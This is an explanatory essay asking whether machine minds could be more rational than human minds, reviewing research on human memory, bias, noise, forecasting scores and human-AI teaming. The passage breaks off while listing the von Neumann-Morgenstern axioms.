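# Would machine minds be more rational than human minds, and should people use AI to extend their own reasoning?

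## The argument and what it means to be rational

Psychology, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) research all bear on whether a machine could reason better than a person. People who ask this question also tend to ask whether humans should do some of their own thinking with machines if machines can reason better.

Lowe (2000), in *Human rationality and artificial intelligence*, traced the comparison between people and machines to two developments. Some AI researchers had begun to claim that a suitably programmed computer literally thinks and reasons, and some experimental psychologists had begun to doubt that people reason as well as they suppose. Anyone who accepts both views arrives at what Lowe called the "strange proposition" that machines may soon count as more rational than the people who made them.

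From there it is a short way to practical advice. The whole argument runs in five steps:

1. Human reasoning is forgetful, biased and slow.
2. A machine need not share these faults.
3. So a machine mind could be more rational than a human mind.
4. People who reason with such a machine would form better beliefs and make better decisions.
5. They would keep their own values while doing so.

Each step needs its own evidence. Laboratory experiments on people can establish that human reasoning is faulty, but they can't establish anything about machines, which requires theory and tests of actual systems. Only experiments in which people use machines can settle whether people gain from reasoning with them. Finding out whether they keep their values takes long-term studies of opinion and some philosophy, because it is not obvious what counts as keeping a value.

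One step can also hold while the next fails. People may be forgetful and biased, and a machine that learned from their writing may be biased in the same ways. A machine may reason better than a person who then ignores its good advice and follows its bad advice. Someone may make better decisions for years with a machine's help and come to want things they would once have rejected. Step 4 does not depend on step 3, though it may appear to. People could gain from reasoning with machines even if no machine were ever more rational than they are, just as an accountant does better with a calculator that is not more rational than the accountant in any interesting sense.

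### Where the argument comes from

The advice to think with machines goes back at least to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. The paper starts from a record he kept, in the spring and summer of 1957, of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: looking for information, plotting graphs, telling an assistant how to plot them. He once had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, no two of which used the same measure of noise. Once he had spent several hours calculating comparable figures, he saw the answer in a few seconds.

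Licklider studied only himself, as he admitted. He found that clerical work slowed him down and that, to a degree that embarrassed him, he chose problems according to whether the clerical work was feasible. This is a narrower fault than the first step of the argument suggests, since he was not complaining of bias.

Licklider's remedy was a partnership he called symbiosis, after the relation between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other. People would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge results. Computers would do the routine work in between, fast enough to keep up with a train of thought. But he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would do most of the thinking in the distant future. The partnership was for the interim, which might last ten years or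 five hundred.

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, focused more on the human user. He defined augmenting someone's intellect as increasing that person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as he or she needs to, and solve it. He wanted to improve the whole system, which included the person, artifacts (physical tools, including computers), language (the concepts and symbols the person thinks in), methodology (ways of organising the work) and the training needed to use them. Engelbart pictured an architect designing a building at a screen, who digs the site into a hillside, raises walls and moves the whole structure five feet. The computer, which Engelbart called the "clerk", calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

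Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, treats Licklider and Engelbart as founders of rival schools, with Licklider seeing the computer as a colleague and Engelbart seeing it as a tool. Licklider did want to think with a computer as one thinks with a colleague, but Tong goes too far in calling the partnership "co-equal". Licklider gave the computer a clearly secondary part in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant, and left the leading contributions to people.

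Neither of them dwelt on human irrationality. That part of the case is easiest to find in the work of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Kluge*, he described the mind as what engineers call a kluge, a clumsy, cobbled-together contraption. In a later essay he listed its weak points: shaky memory, poor self-control, limited computing power, and a tendency to make errors such as confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and anchoring (staying too close to the first number one hears). He concluded that AI should supplement people where they are weak, as calculators and databases already do, rather than copy them. In his view, intelligence has many dimensions, and machines are far ahead of people on some and far behind on others, so he did not conclude that machines are more intelligent. Marcus therefore accepts the first and fourth steps of the argument but, for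 the machines he was writing about, does not accept the third.

A 2026 review of the book, *Gary Marcus’s Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, makes a good objection to how Marcus reaches the first step. An apparent flaw in the mind may be a botch of evolution, but it may equally be an adaptation to a recurring problem, a trade-off in which improving one feature worsens another, or a once useful habit in a new environment. The review objects that Marcus goes straight from finding an error to calling it a botch because he measures the mind against a perfect machine. For example, he would have liked human memory to work by addresses, as a computer's does. But a memory that keeps everything has drawbacks, and forgetting may be useful. The review cites a 1993 experiment in which Jeffrey Elman tried to teach grammar to a neural network, a program that learns from examples. With an extensive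 memory, the network failed to learn the core concepts. When Elman made it forget everything after a few words, it learned basic rules, and as he then enlarged its memory, it learned a fuller set. This does not justify every human lapse, but it does mean that the human mind has to be compared with one somebody could actually build.

### Why a machine might lack human faults

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives the fullest statement of the first three steps. Sotala uses "digital mind" to mean any mind that runs on a computer, whether copied from a human brain or built from scratch. He says people make errors because their brains have limited computing power and rely on assumptions that fail in a modern environment, and because they may have evolved to hold beliefs that win them allies, whether or not those beliefs are true. In his example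 of a mental shortcut, a person asked how much a company will have grown in five years instead answers the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. A digital mind might rewrite such a shortcut, and one built from scratch might never have had it.

Sotala has some indirect evidence that limited computing power causes bias: people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias (thinking afterwards that one knew all along). He presents his other claims only as possibilities. Nearly all the advantages he lists depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, and he calls it an open question how far anyone could achieve them.

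The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the hardware case for machine minds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information at once, and brains tire after a few hours. These are solid points about speed and memory, but they don't show that machines would be less biased, because a fast machine that follows a bad rule still gets the wrong answer.

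The minds in these arguments also differ from the machines that people now use. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text, and current chat assistants run on such models. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The mind built from scratch that Sotala describes need not be based on human habits of thought, whereas a language model learns from what people wrote. Researchers have to test whether it picks up people's errors along with their knowledge, because nobody can deduce this from the fact that it runs on a computer.

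### True beliefs and good choices

"More rational" can mean several things, and the argument depends on which is meant. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence and changing them correctly when the evidence changes. Instrumental rationality is choosing what best serves one's goals, given one's beliefs. *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* takes the rules for beliefs from logic and probability theory, and the rules for choices from decision theory. A person may be rational in the first sense but not the second, like a smoker who knows the risks exactly and wants very much to stop, but lights another cigarette.

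Instrumental rationality also does not determine which goals to have. A chess program that finds the strongest move serves the goal of winning, even if its owner wants to lose to a child. So a machine could be more rational than any person and still be a poor partner for someone with other goals. Even if machines could reason better, it would not follow that people would keep their values.

AI researchers have mostly treated rationality as maximising expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) reviews four kinds of rationality distinguished by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A perfectly rational agent always acts as successfully as its information allows. A calculatively rational agent could in principle compute the perfect decision. An agent with meta-level rationality chooses well which computations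 to carry out before acting. A boundedly optimal agent does as well as possible with the computing resources it has.

Whether people or machines are more rational depends a good deal on whether we judge them by perfection or by bounded optimality. A rule of thumb that falls short of perfection may still be the best thing a brain can do in two seconds. A machine with a million times the computing power could come closer to the perfect answer while making worse use of that power. Closeness to the right answer matters to someone who wants advice, but bounded optimality is the relevant standard for judging whether the human mind is badly made. In the first step of the argument, it is easy to shift from one standard to the other.

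*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* also objects to the whole approach. It argues that if rationality is only maximising utility, then human rationality is reduced to following a set of consistency rules for preferences (the expected-utility axioms), and the ordinary connection between being rational and having reasons is lost. Even readers who reject the paper's alternative can agree that consistency alone is a weak standard.

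Beliefs or choices are coherent when they do not contradict each other, and beliefs are accurate when they are close to the truth. Suppose that tomorrow will be dry. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 90 per cent and the chance of a dry day at 10 per cent is coherent, because the chances add up to 100, but badly wrong. Another person says 10 per cent for rain and 80 per cent for dry. These estimates are incoherent because they add up to only 90, yet they are much closer to the truth. Removing contradictions from a system's answers therefore does not guarantee better answers.

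### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on 80 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Researchers commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A lower score means more accurate forecasts.

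A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so anyone can get 0.25 without knowing anything about the events. Someone who always says 0.8 beats that score on average only if the events happen more than 65 per cent of the time. If they happen half the time, the average score is 0.34.

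In general, if a forecaster says p and the events happen with frequency q, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the penalty for poor calibration and is zero when p equals q. The other part is the uncertainty that remains among events to which the forecaster assigns the same probability. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says 30 per cent every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. A colleague who can separate days with a 90 per cent chance of rain from those with a 10 per cent chance is also perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.09. Good calibration alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer one forecaster, human or machine, to another.

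### Bias and noise

*From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* defines a cognitive bias as a particular way of violating logic, probability theory or decision theory. For measuring judgments, it is more useful to define bias as error in the same direction each time. Noise is unwanted variation among judgments of the same case, as when two doctors read the same scan differently, or one doctor reads it differently on Monday and on Friday.

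For numerical estimates the two combine in a simple way. Write each error as b + d, where b is the average error (the bias) and d is the deviation from that average on a given occasion. The square is b² + 2bd + d². Since d averages to zero, the middle term vanishes, and what remains is

average squared error = bias² + variance,

where the variance, the average of d², measures the noise.

A judge who is always 3 units too high has a bias of 3 and a variance of 0, so the mean squared error is 9. Another judge has no bias, but their estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 4. Their variance and mean squared error are both 16, so the biased judge is more accurate. Evidence that people are biased, or that a machine is not, doesn't by itself show which judges better, because the noise may matter more.

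Averaging changes the result. If four independent judges are unbiased but noisy, averaging their estimates cuts the squared error from 16 to 4. Four judges who are all 3 units too high still have a squared error of 9 when averaged, as would four thousand. It is therefore unwise to treat agreement among many copies of one AI model like agreement among many independent experts, because asking more copies reduces the noise but not any bias they share.

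### Replacing people, helping them, and doing better than either

If the machine does judge better, it could either replace human judgment or help the person to judge. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone measure the value of this help in two ways, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and again in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which statistically pools experiments on people working with AI. The first, augmentation, means that a person does better with AI than without it. The second, synergy, means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

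Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 per cent of cases correctly, an AI system 85 per cent, and the doctor using the system 80 per cent. This is augmentation without synergy, because the doctor does ten points better with the system than without it, but five points worse than the system alone. An advertiser could accurately cite the gain, and an advocate of automation the loss. Experimenters often don't measure how the AI performs alone, so their results can't show whether there was synergy. Of the 1,955 comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues collected between people with and without AI, only 171 came with that measurement.

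Engelbart's own definition of augmentation was more demanding in one respect, because he counted better comprehension as well as better solutions. A student who copies a correct answer from a chat assistant scores higher than before without understanding any more. This is augmentation by the experimental measure, but it meets at most half of Engelbart's definition.

Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, worries that when an AI system beats people on a narrow criterion, people can use the result to justify handing it more decisions. Considerations that the criterion leaves out may then disappear from those decisions, and people may have no way to notice. Koon wants designers to build tools that supply evidence for and against a person's hypothesis and leave the conclusion to the person. Such tools give up some of the speed that makes AI attractive, and experiments are needed to test whether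 people judge better with them than they would by accepting the machine's answer.

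## Experiments on human memory, bias and speed

The argument starts from the claim that human reasoning is forgetful, biased and slow. Psychologists have been measuring these faults for well over a century. Hermann Ebbinghaus began measuring forgetting in Germany around 1880, using only himself as a subject.

### Forgetting

Ebbinghaus wanted material without meaning, so he invented syllables and arranged them in rows of thirteen. He read a row aloud until he could recite it, then relearned it after a delay. He calculated his "savings", or how much less effort the row took the second time. Someone who needs 25 repetitions at first and 20 a day later has saved 5 out of 25, or 20 per cent.

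One person's results are weak support for a general law of memory. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (2015), Murre and Dros repeated the experiment, but again with only one subject. Dros himself, then aged 22, spent about 70 hours learning and relearning Dutch-sounding syllables. The table gives the percentage savings for Ebbinghaus, Dros, and Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

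| Delay before relearning | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58 | 54 | 44 | 47 |
| 1 hour | 44 | 43 | 33 | 37 |
| 9 hours | 36 | 29 | 27 | 28 |
| 1 day | 34 | 32 | 27 | 32 |
| 2 days | 28 | 37 | 29 | 23 |
| 6 days | 25 | 31 | 21 | 17 |
| 31 days | 21 | 26 | 20 | 4 |

All four people lost about half of what they had learned within roughly 20 minutes to an hour, and forgot much more slowly after that. Dros's saving at the end was unusually low compared with the others', at 4 per cent measured in repetitions and 9 per cent in learning time. He had learned all of the 31-day lists close together near the start of the experiment, and Murre and Dros suspect that this may have lowered his result. They also think the curve has a small upward jump at one day, which some researchers attribute to sleep.

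Four subjects are not many, but *Remarkably reproducible psychological (memory) phenomena in the classroom* counts Ebbinghaus's results among the psychological findings that replicate reliably even in tiny samples. What savings mean for everyday memory is less clear. Murre and Dros point out that an imaginary person who learned any row at one reading and forgot it completely within ten minutes would score 100 per cent savings at every delay, because relearning would also always take one reading. In the measure's favour, *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) proves mathematically that savings do not depend on how well the person originally learned the material. Nonsense syllables are also about the hardest material to remember, so the curve should not be read as the rate at which people forget what they care about.

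The psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler questioned whether forgetting is a fault. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), they studied how quickly information stops being useful by looking at words in New York Times headlines, words that parents spoke to small children, and the senders of Anderson's e-mail. In each case, the longer it had been since an item last turned up, the less likely it was to turn up today. The chance fell steeply at first and then slowly, much as memory does. A memory that kept ready whatever its owner was most likely to need would therefore forget on roughly the schedule that Ebbinghaus found.

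Anderson and Schooler's argument is a good reason not to call forgetting a defect, and it fits with Elman's finding that a network with too much memory failed to learn grammar. But it shows only that forgetting is useful on average. A doctor who has not seen a rare drug interaction for nine years will probably not need to remember it today, but forgetting it can still harm a patient who has it today. The argument also assumes that keeping old information accessible takes a lot of resources. That may well be true of a brain, but a computer with cheap storage and fast search has less reason to forget.

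### Working memory

People can also hold only a limited amount of information in mind while they reason with it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items, although Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, says that Miller meant this partly as a rhetorical device. Cowan's estimate is about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit. The digits 106617891945 are twelve items to most people but three chunks to anyone who sees the dates 1066, 1789 and 1945 in them.

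The estimate of four holds only when the experimenter knows what the chunks are. Cowan therefore relies on experiments that overload people with information or stop them from grouping items together. Without these precautions, the count depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports spans of about eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. Theorists still disagree about what limits capacity, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes. Many models attribute the limit to a finite supply of attention, while others include a separate store for each kind of material.

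Everyone in this dispute agrees that working memory is small. If a decision depends on ten considerations that all affect one another, nobody can hold them all in mind at once. People work around this limit by learning to group information into larger chunks and, more often, by writing things down, so it hinders them more in conversation than when they can take notes.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

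Their simplest example is a typist copying a manuscript. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word that makes 10 keystrokes a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry 5 or 6 bits, but English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess the next letter. Each character carries only about 1 bit, and so

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

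Meister explained the figure to The Transmitter by saying the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second. Ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

In general, Zheng and Meister define the rate as

I = H(A) − H(A|C).

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about which action a person will take in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. This remainder counts as noise, and it is zero if the typist makes no mistakes.

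To rule out the possibility that only the fingers are slow, Zheng and Meister consider people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, because these competitors finish looking before they start moving. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so taking in one arrangement means absorbing about 65 bits. A record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, at nearly 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits a second.

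"About 10" is a loose summary of these results. Zheng and Meister's table also lists 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, which Angle wrote for a company that makes brain implants, describes the same evidence as a limit of less than 50. Estimates for speech depend on what is counted, and *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites one of about 39 bits a second, based on sounds, and another of about 13, based on words. Zheng and Meister reply that errors of this size hardly matter when the gap between the senses and behaviour is a factor of a hundred million. They are right about that gap, but anyone comparing a person with a machine should treat the figure as somewhere between 5 and 50.

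Another objection is that the method ignores most of what the body does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the method counts which key a person presses as information, but not how hard they press it. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. This objection matters for brain science but has little bearing on whether AI can help people reason, since reasoning doesn't depend on movements like walking.

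Bits per second measure how fast people choose, not how well, which is the more serious problem for the question of rationality. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so choosing one takes a little under 5 bits. A grandmaster who thinks for ten minutes works at less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A beginner who moves at once has a far higher rate but ends up in a worse position.

Zheng and Meister also observe that people follow one train of thought at a time, which is more relevant to reasoning. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would look much smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't. A computer with enough processors can examine many lines at once, so people are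 at a disadvantage here. Zheng and Meister also claim that machines will clearly excel at every human task because computing power doubles every two years, but their measurements don't support that claim.

If the limit is as firm as Zheng and Meister believe, it also restricts how people could join their thinking to a machine's. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink exists to give the brain a faster connection to computers, so that people can be "symbiotic with AI". Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and that he could just use a telephone instead. They have not tested this prediction, but it suggests that thinking speed, rather than typing speed, holds people back.

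### Anchors, stereotypes and frames

Limits on memory and speed make people less capable. Bias is worse, because it leads people to err in a predictable direction even when they have the information they need. Most of the evidence goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they proposed that people replace hard questions about probability with easier ones. They called these shortcuts heuristics and described them as generally useful but sometimes leading to severe errors.

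In an experiment on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among people who had seen it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. People can also anchor on their own half-finished work. In another experiment, they gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median guess was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in the opposite order. The correct answer is 40,320.

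Another of their experiments tested whether people use base rates, meaning how common something is before one looks at the particular case. People read short descriptions of individuals from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Half of them learned that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half learned the reverse. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. A given description is equally strong evidence in both groups, so the odds that it belongs to an engineer should differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. But people gave nearly the same answers in both groups. They used the base rate correctly when they had no description, but when a description contained nothing relevant, they put the chance at 50 per cent whichever group they had been told about.

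People are also overconfident. When researchers asked people for ranges that should contain the true value 98 per cent of the time, about 30 per cent of the ranges missed it. Tversky and Kahneman report that this happened with both sophisticated and naive subjects, and that scoring rules that reward good calibration did not eliminate it.

Tversky and Kahneman published their most famous problem in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. About 85 per cent of the students who answered thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Some critics reply that people hear "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", and so misread the question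 rather than reason badly. This probably explains some of the answers. The wording does matter. When Tversky and Kahneman asked a similar question about heart attacks, 65 per cent of people made the mistake when they estimated percentages of men in a survey, but only 25 per cent did when they estimated how many men out of 100.

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same options differently. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and another had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second there was a one-third chance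 that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

Psychology has since had to withdraw many famous results, but these have held up fairly well. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 experiments on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The effect in the disease problem appeared again but shrank from about 1.1 standard deviations to about 0.6. Four anchoring questions, including one about the height of Mount Everest, all produced larger effects than in the original study. The project failed to replicate two experiments in which a glimpse of a flag or of money had shifted people's political opinions. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) went to 19 countries to repeat Kahneman and Tversky's early work on risky choices and found most of the original patterns, often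 in weaker form.

### The first answer that comes to mind

Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, published in 2005, uses three questions to measure whether people check an answer that seems obvious. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people have to say what the ball costs.

Most people think of 10 cents for the price of the ball. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. The algebra is easy, and anyone who adds up the two prices will notice the mistake.

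Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American students. Only 17 per cent answered all three questions correctly, and 33 per cent got none right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fewer than half got full marks. People who wrongly answered 10 cents thought the question was easier than people who correctly answered 5 cents. The first group guessed that 92 per cent of others would solve it, and the second group guessed 62 per cent. Some of the failures must come from weak arithmetic, since people who are good with numbers do better on the test, but that doesn't explain why the people who got the question wrong thought it was easier.

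### One positive test

Neglecting base rates does the most harm when people have to act on a test result. Suppose that 1 per cent of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and that the test detects 80 per cent of cancers but gives a false alarm in 9.6 per cent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about a 7.8 per cent chance of having cancer.

By Bayes' rule, the answer is the chance of having cancer and testing positive, divided by the chance of testing positive for any reason:

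(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 0.078.

She has about a 7.8 per cent chance of having the disease. The physician David Eddy gave doctors a nearly identical problem in an informal survey that he described in 1982, and about 95 out of 100 answered around 75 per cent. They seem to have confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test.

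The same information can be given as counts. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and 8 of those ten test positive. About 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 7.8 per cent. This calculation is shorter because there is nothing to multiply, and nobody can forget the base rate because the counts already include it.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist and the best-known critic of the research on biases, used this to argue that people's errors come mostly from how experimenters present the problem. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), he and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems of this type. The students reasoned correctly in 16 per cent of cases when they saw percentages and in 46 per cent when they saw counts. Gigerenzer's explanation is that people evolved to learn from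 cases they met one at a time, and that percentages are a fairly recent invention.

The improvement is real, but later studies mostly found lower scores in both formats. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) pooled the experiments and found that about 4 per cent of answers were correct with percentages and 24 per cent with counts, so most people still got it wrong in the easier format. Test leaflets and news reports usually give percentages, so people who can't use them have a problem whether or not evolution explains the difficulty.

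### Professionals who disagree

Two people can also give different answers to the same problem without sharing a bias. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an audit of this variation at an insurance company. Underwriters, who decide what to charge for a policy, independently set premiums for the same realistic cases. The researchers then compared pairs of underwriters by dividing the gap between their two premiums by the average of the two. If one underwriter asks $8,000 and another $14,000, the gap of $6,000 is 55 per cent of the $11,000 average.

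That was also the median result in the audit. Executives asked by Kahneman and colleagues typically expected about 10 per cent. Claims adjusters, who estimate what the company will have to pay out, differed by 43 per cent.

An audit of this kind can be done without knowing the correct premiums, because identical cases should get the same premium whatever the right one is. This makes noise easier to establish than bias. The differences between underwriters also meant that a customer's price depended heavily on who was free, which probably no one intended. Noise adds to average squared error just as bias does, so an account of human error that lists only biases leaves out a good part of it.

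### When a simple rule wins

Gigerenzer's broader reply to the research on biases is that a rule of thumb is rational if it works well in the environment where people use it. He calls this ecological rationality. Laboratory problems such as Linda's have one correct answer under logic or probability theory. But in most of life people don't know all the options or the probabilities, so a simple rule can beat a complex one.

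One such rule is "take the best". To judge which of two cities is larger, a person using it starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether either city is a national capital. If that clue separates the cities, the person chooses accordingly and ignores the other clues. If not, they go on to the next one. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 real data sets. Regression was more accurate on the data used to fit it, with 77 per cent correct against 75. On new data take the best was more accurate, with 71 per cent against 68, because regression had partly fitted accidents in the original sample. The simple rule had more bias but less variance, and on new data the lower variance outweighed the extra bias.

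Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared 14 sophisticated methods for choosing an investment portfolio with the simple rule of dividing money equally among all the options. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal division. They calculated that, for a portfolio of 25 assets, the classic optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before it could be expected to beat the simple rule.

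Gigerenzer is right that ignoring information is not always a mistake, so a machine won't necessarily reason better just because it considers more. But his argument is a limited defence of human reasoning. The success of the take-the-best rule doesn't show that people use it, or that they use it in the right places, and its advantage over regression depends on scarce data. His argument also doesn't justify letting a wheel of fortune influence estimates about the membership of the United Nations, because the wheel provides no information about it in any environment. A computer can also follow a simple rule, and it won't apply the rule inconsistently out of boredom or fondness for a customer, as a person might.

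### Making the best use of a limited brain

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths defend people on other grounds. Their *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) judges the human mind by bounded optimality, meaning how well an agent does with the computing power it has. On this view, people should use the mental strategy with the highest expected value after subtracting for the time and effort of thinking. The researcher makes assumptions about what a brain can do and how much time and effort each operation takes, works out the best strategy under those assumptions, and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

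Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues applied this idea to anchoring in 2018. As a simple illustration, suppose someone starts at an anchor 40 points from the best estimate, each step of thinking halves the remaining distance, and the effort of each step counts as much as 4 points of error. After two steps, error and effort add up to 10 + 8 = 18. After three steps the total is 5 + 12 = 17, and after four it is 2.5 + 16 = 18.5. The best plan is to stop after three steps, which leaves the estimate 5 points too close to the anchor. If the effort of each step counted as only 1 point, the best plan would be to take five steps, leaving an error of 1.25. An efficient thinker would therefore show some anchoring bias, and the bias should shrink as thinking takes less effort.

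The theory predicts that people with more to gain from accuracy will move further from the anchor. Tversky and Kahneman's finding that payment made no difference counts against it. But Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson (2010) found that payment does move people further from an anchor if they are sure which direction to move in. This supports the idea that people adjust step by step and stop when going further is no longer worth the effort. It doesn't explain why they would start from a number on a wheel when starting from their own rough guess would take no more effort.

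Researchers can choose their assumptions about how much effort thinking takes after seeing the behaviour. With enough freedom in those assumptions, they could explain almost any mistake as the best use of limited mental resources. The approach is more convincing when it predicts how errors change with time pressure or rewards, as it does for anchoring, than when it only justifies errors psychologists already knew about.

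### The faults that survive

Forgetting, a small working memory and a single train of thought limit people's mental capacity, and people reason worse when a problem is too big or moves too fast for them. These limits support the claim that a machine might do better. They don't show that the mind is badly made, because nobody has shown that a brain of the same size and energy budget could do without them.

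Noise among professionals is the hardest of these faults to defend. Neither Gigerenzer nor Lieder and Griffiths offers a defence of one insurer quoting two customers very different prices for the same risk, and Gigerenzer's work makes it look worse, because two underwriters who followed the same simple rule would agree. Overconfidence is also hard to defend, since stating a wide range takes no more computation than stating a narrow one. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people could discover their overconfidence by tallying how often their 90 per cent predictions come true, but almost nobody thinks of grouping events that way. Framing effects persist at about half their original strength, anchoring on irrelevant numbers persists at full strength, and people still neglect base rates when information comes as percentages.

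So the first step of the argument is sound if it means that people make errors they could avoid with the brains they have. But it is a weaker reason for turning to AI than it seems, because several of these errors have simple remedies that don't require a machine that reasons. An insurer can have two underwriters price each risky policy separately and take the average, and a clinic can print "8 out of 103" on its leaflets.

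## Whether theory says a more capable mind must be more rational

People make errors that they could avoid with the brains they have, so a machine might avoid them. Some theorists claim that a sufficiently capable machine almost has to avoid them. They start from a theorem about consistent preferences, add that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money and get nothing in return, and conclude that a capable mind would remove the inconsistencies.

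### Four axioms and a theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns an agent, which can be a person, a company or a machine, that chooses among prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, like a lottery ticket. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: between any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.
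- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
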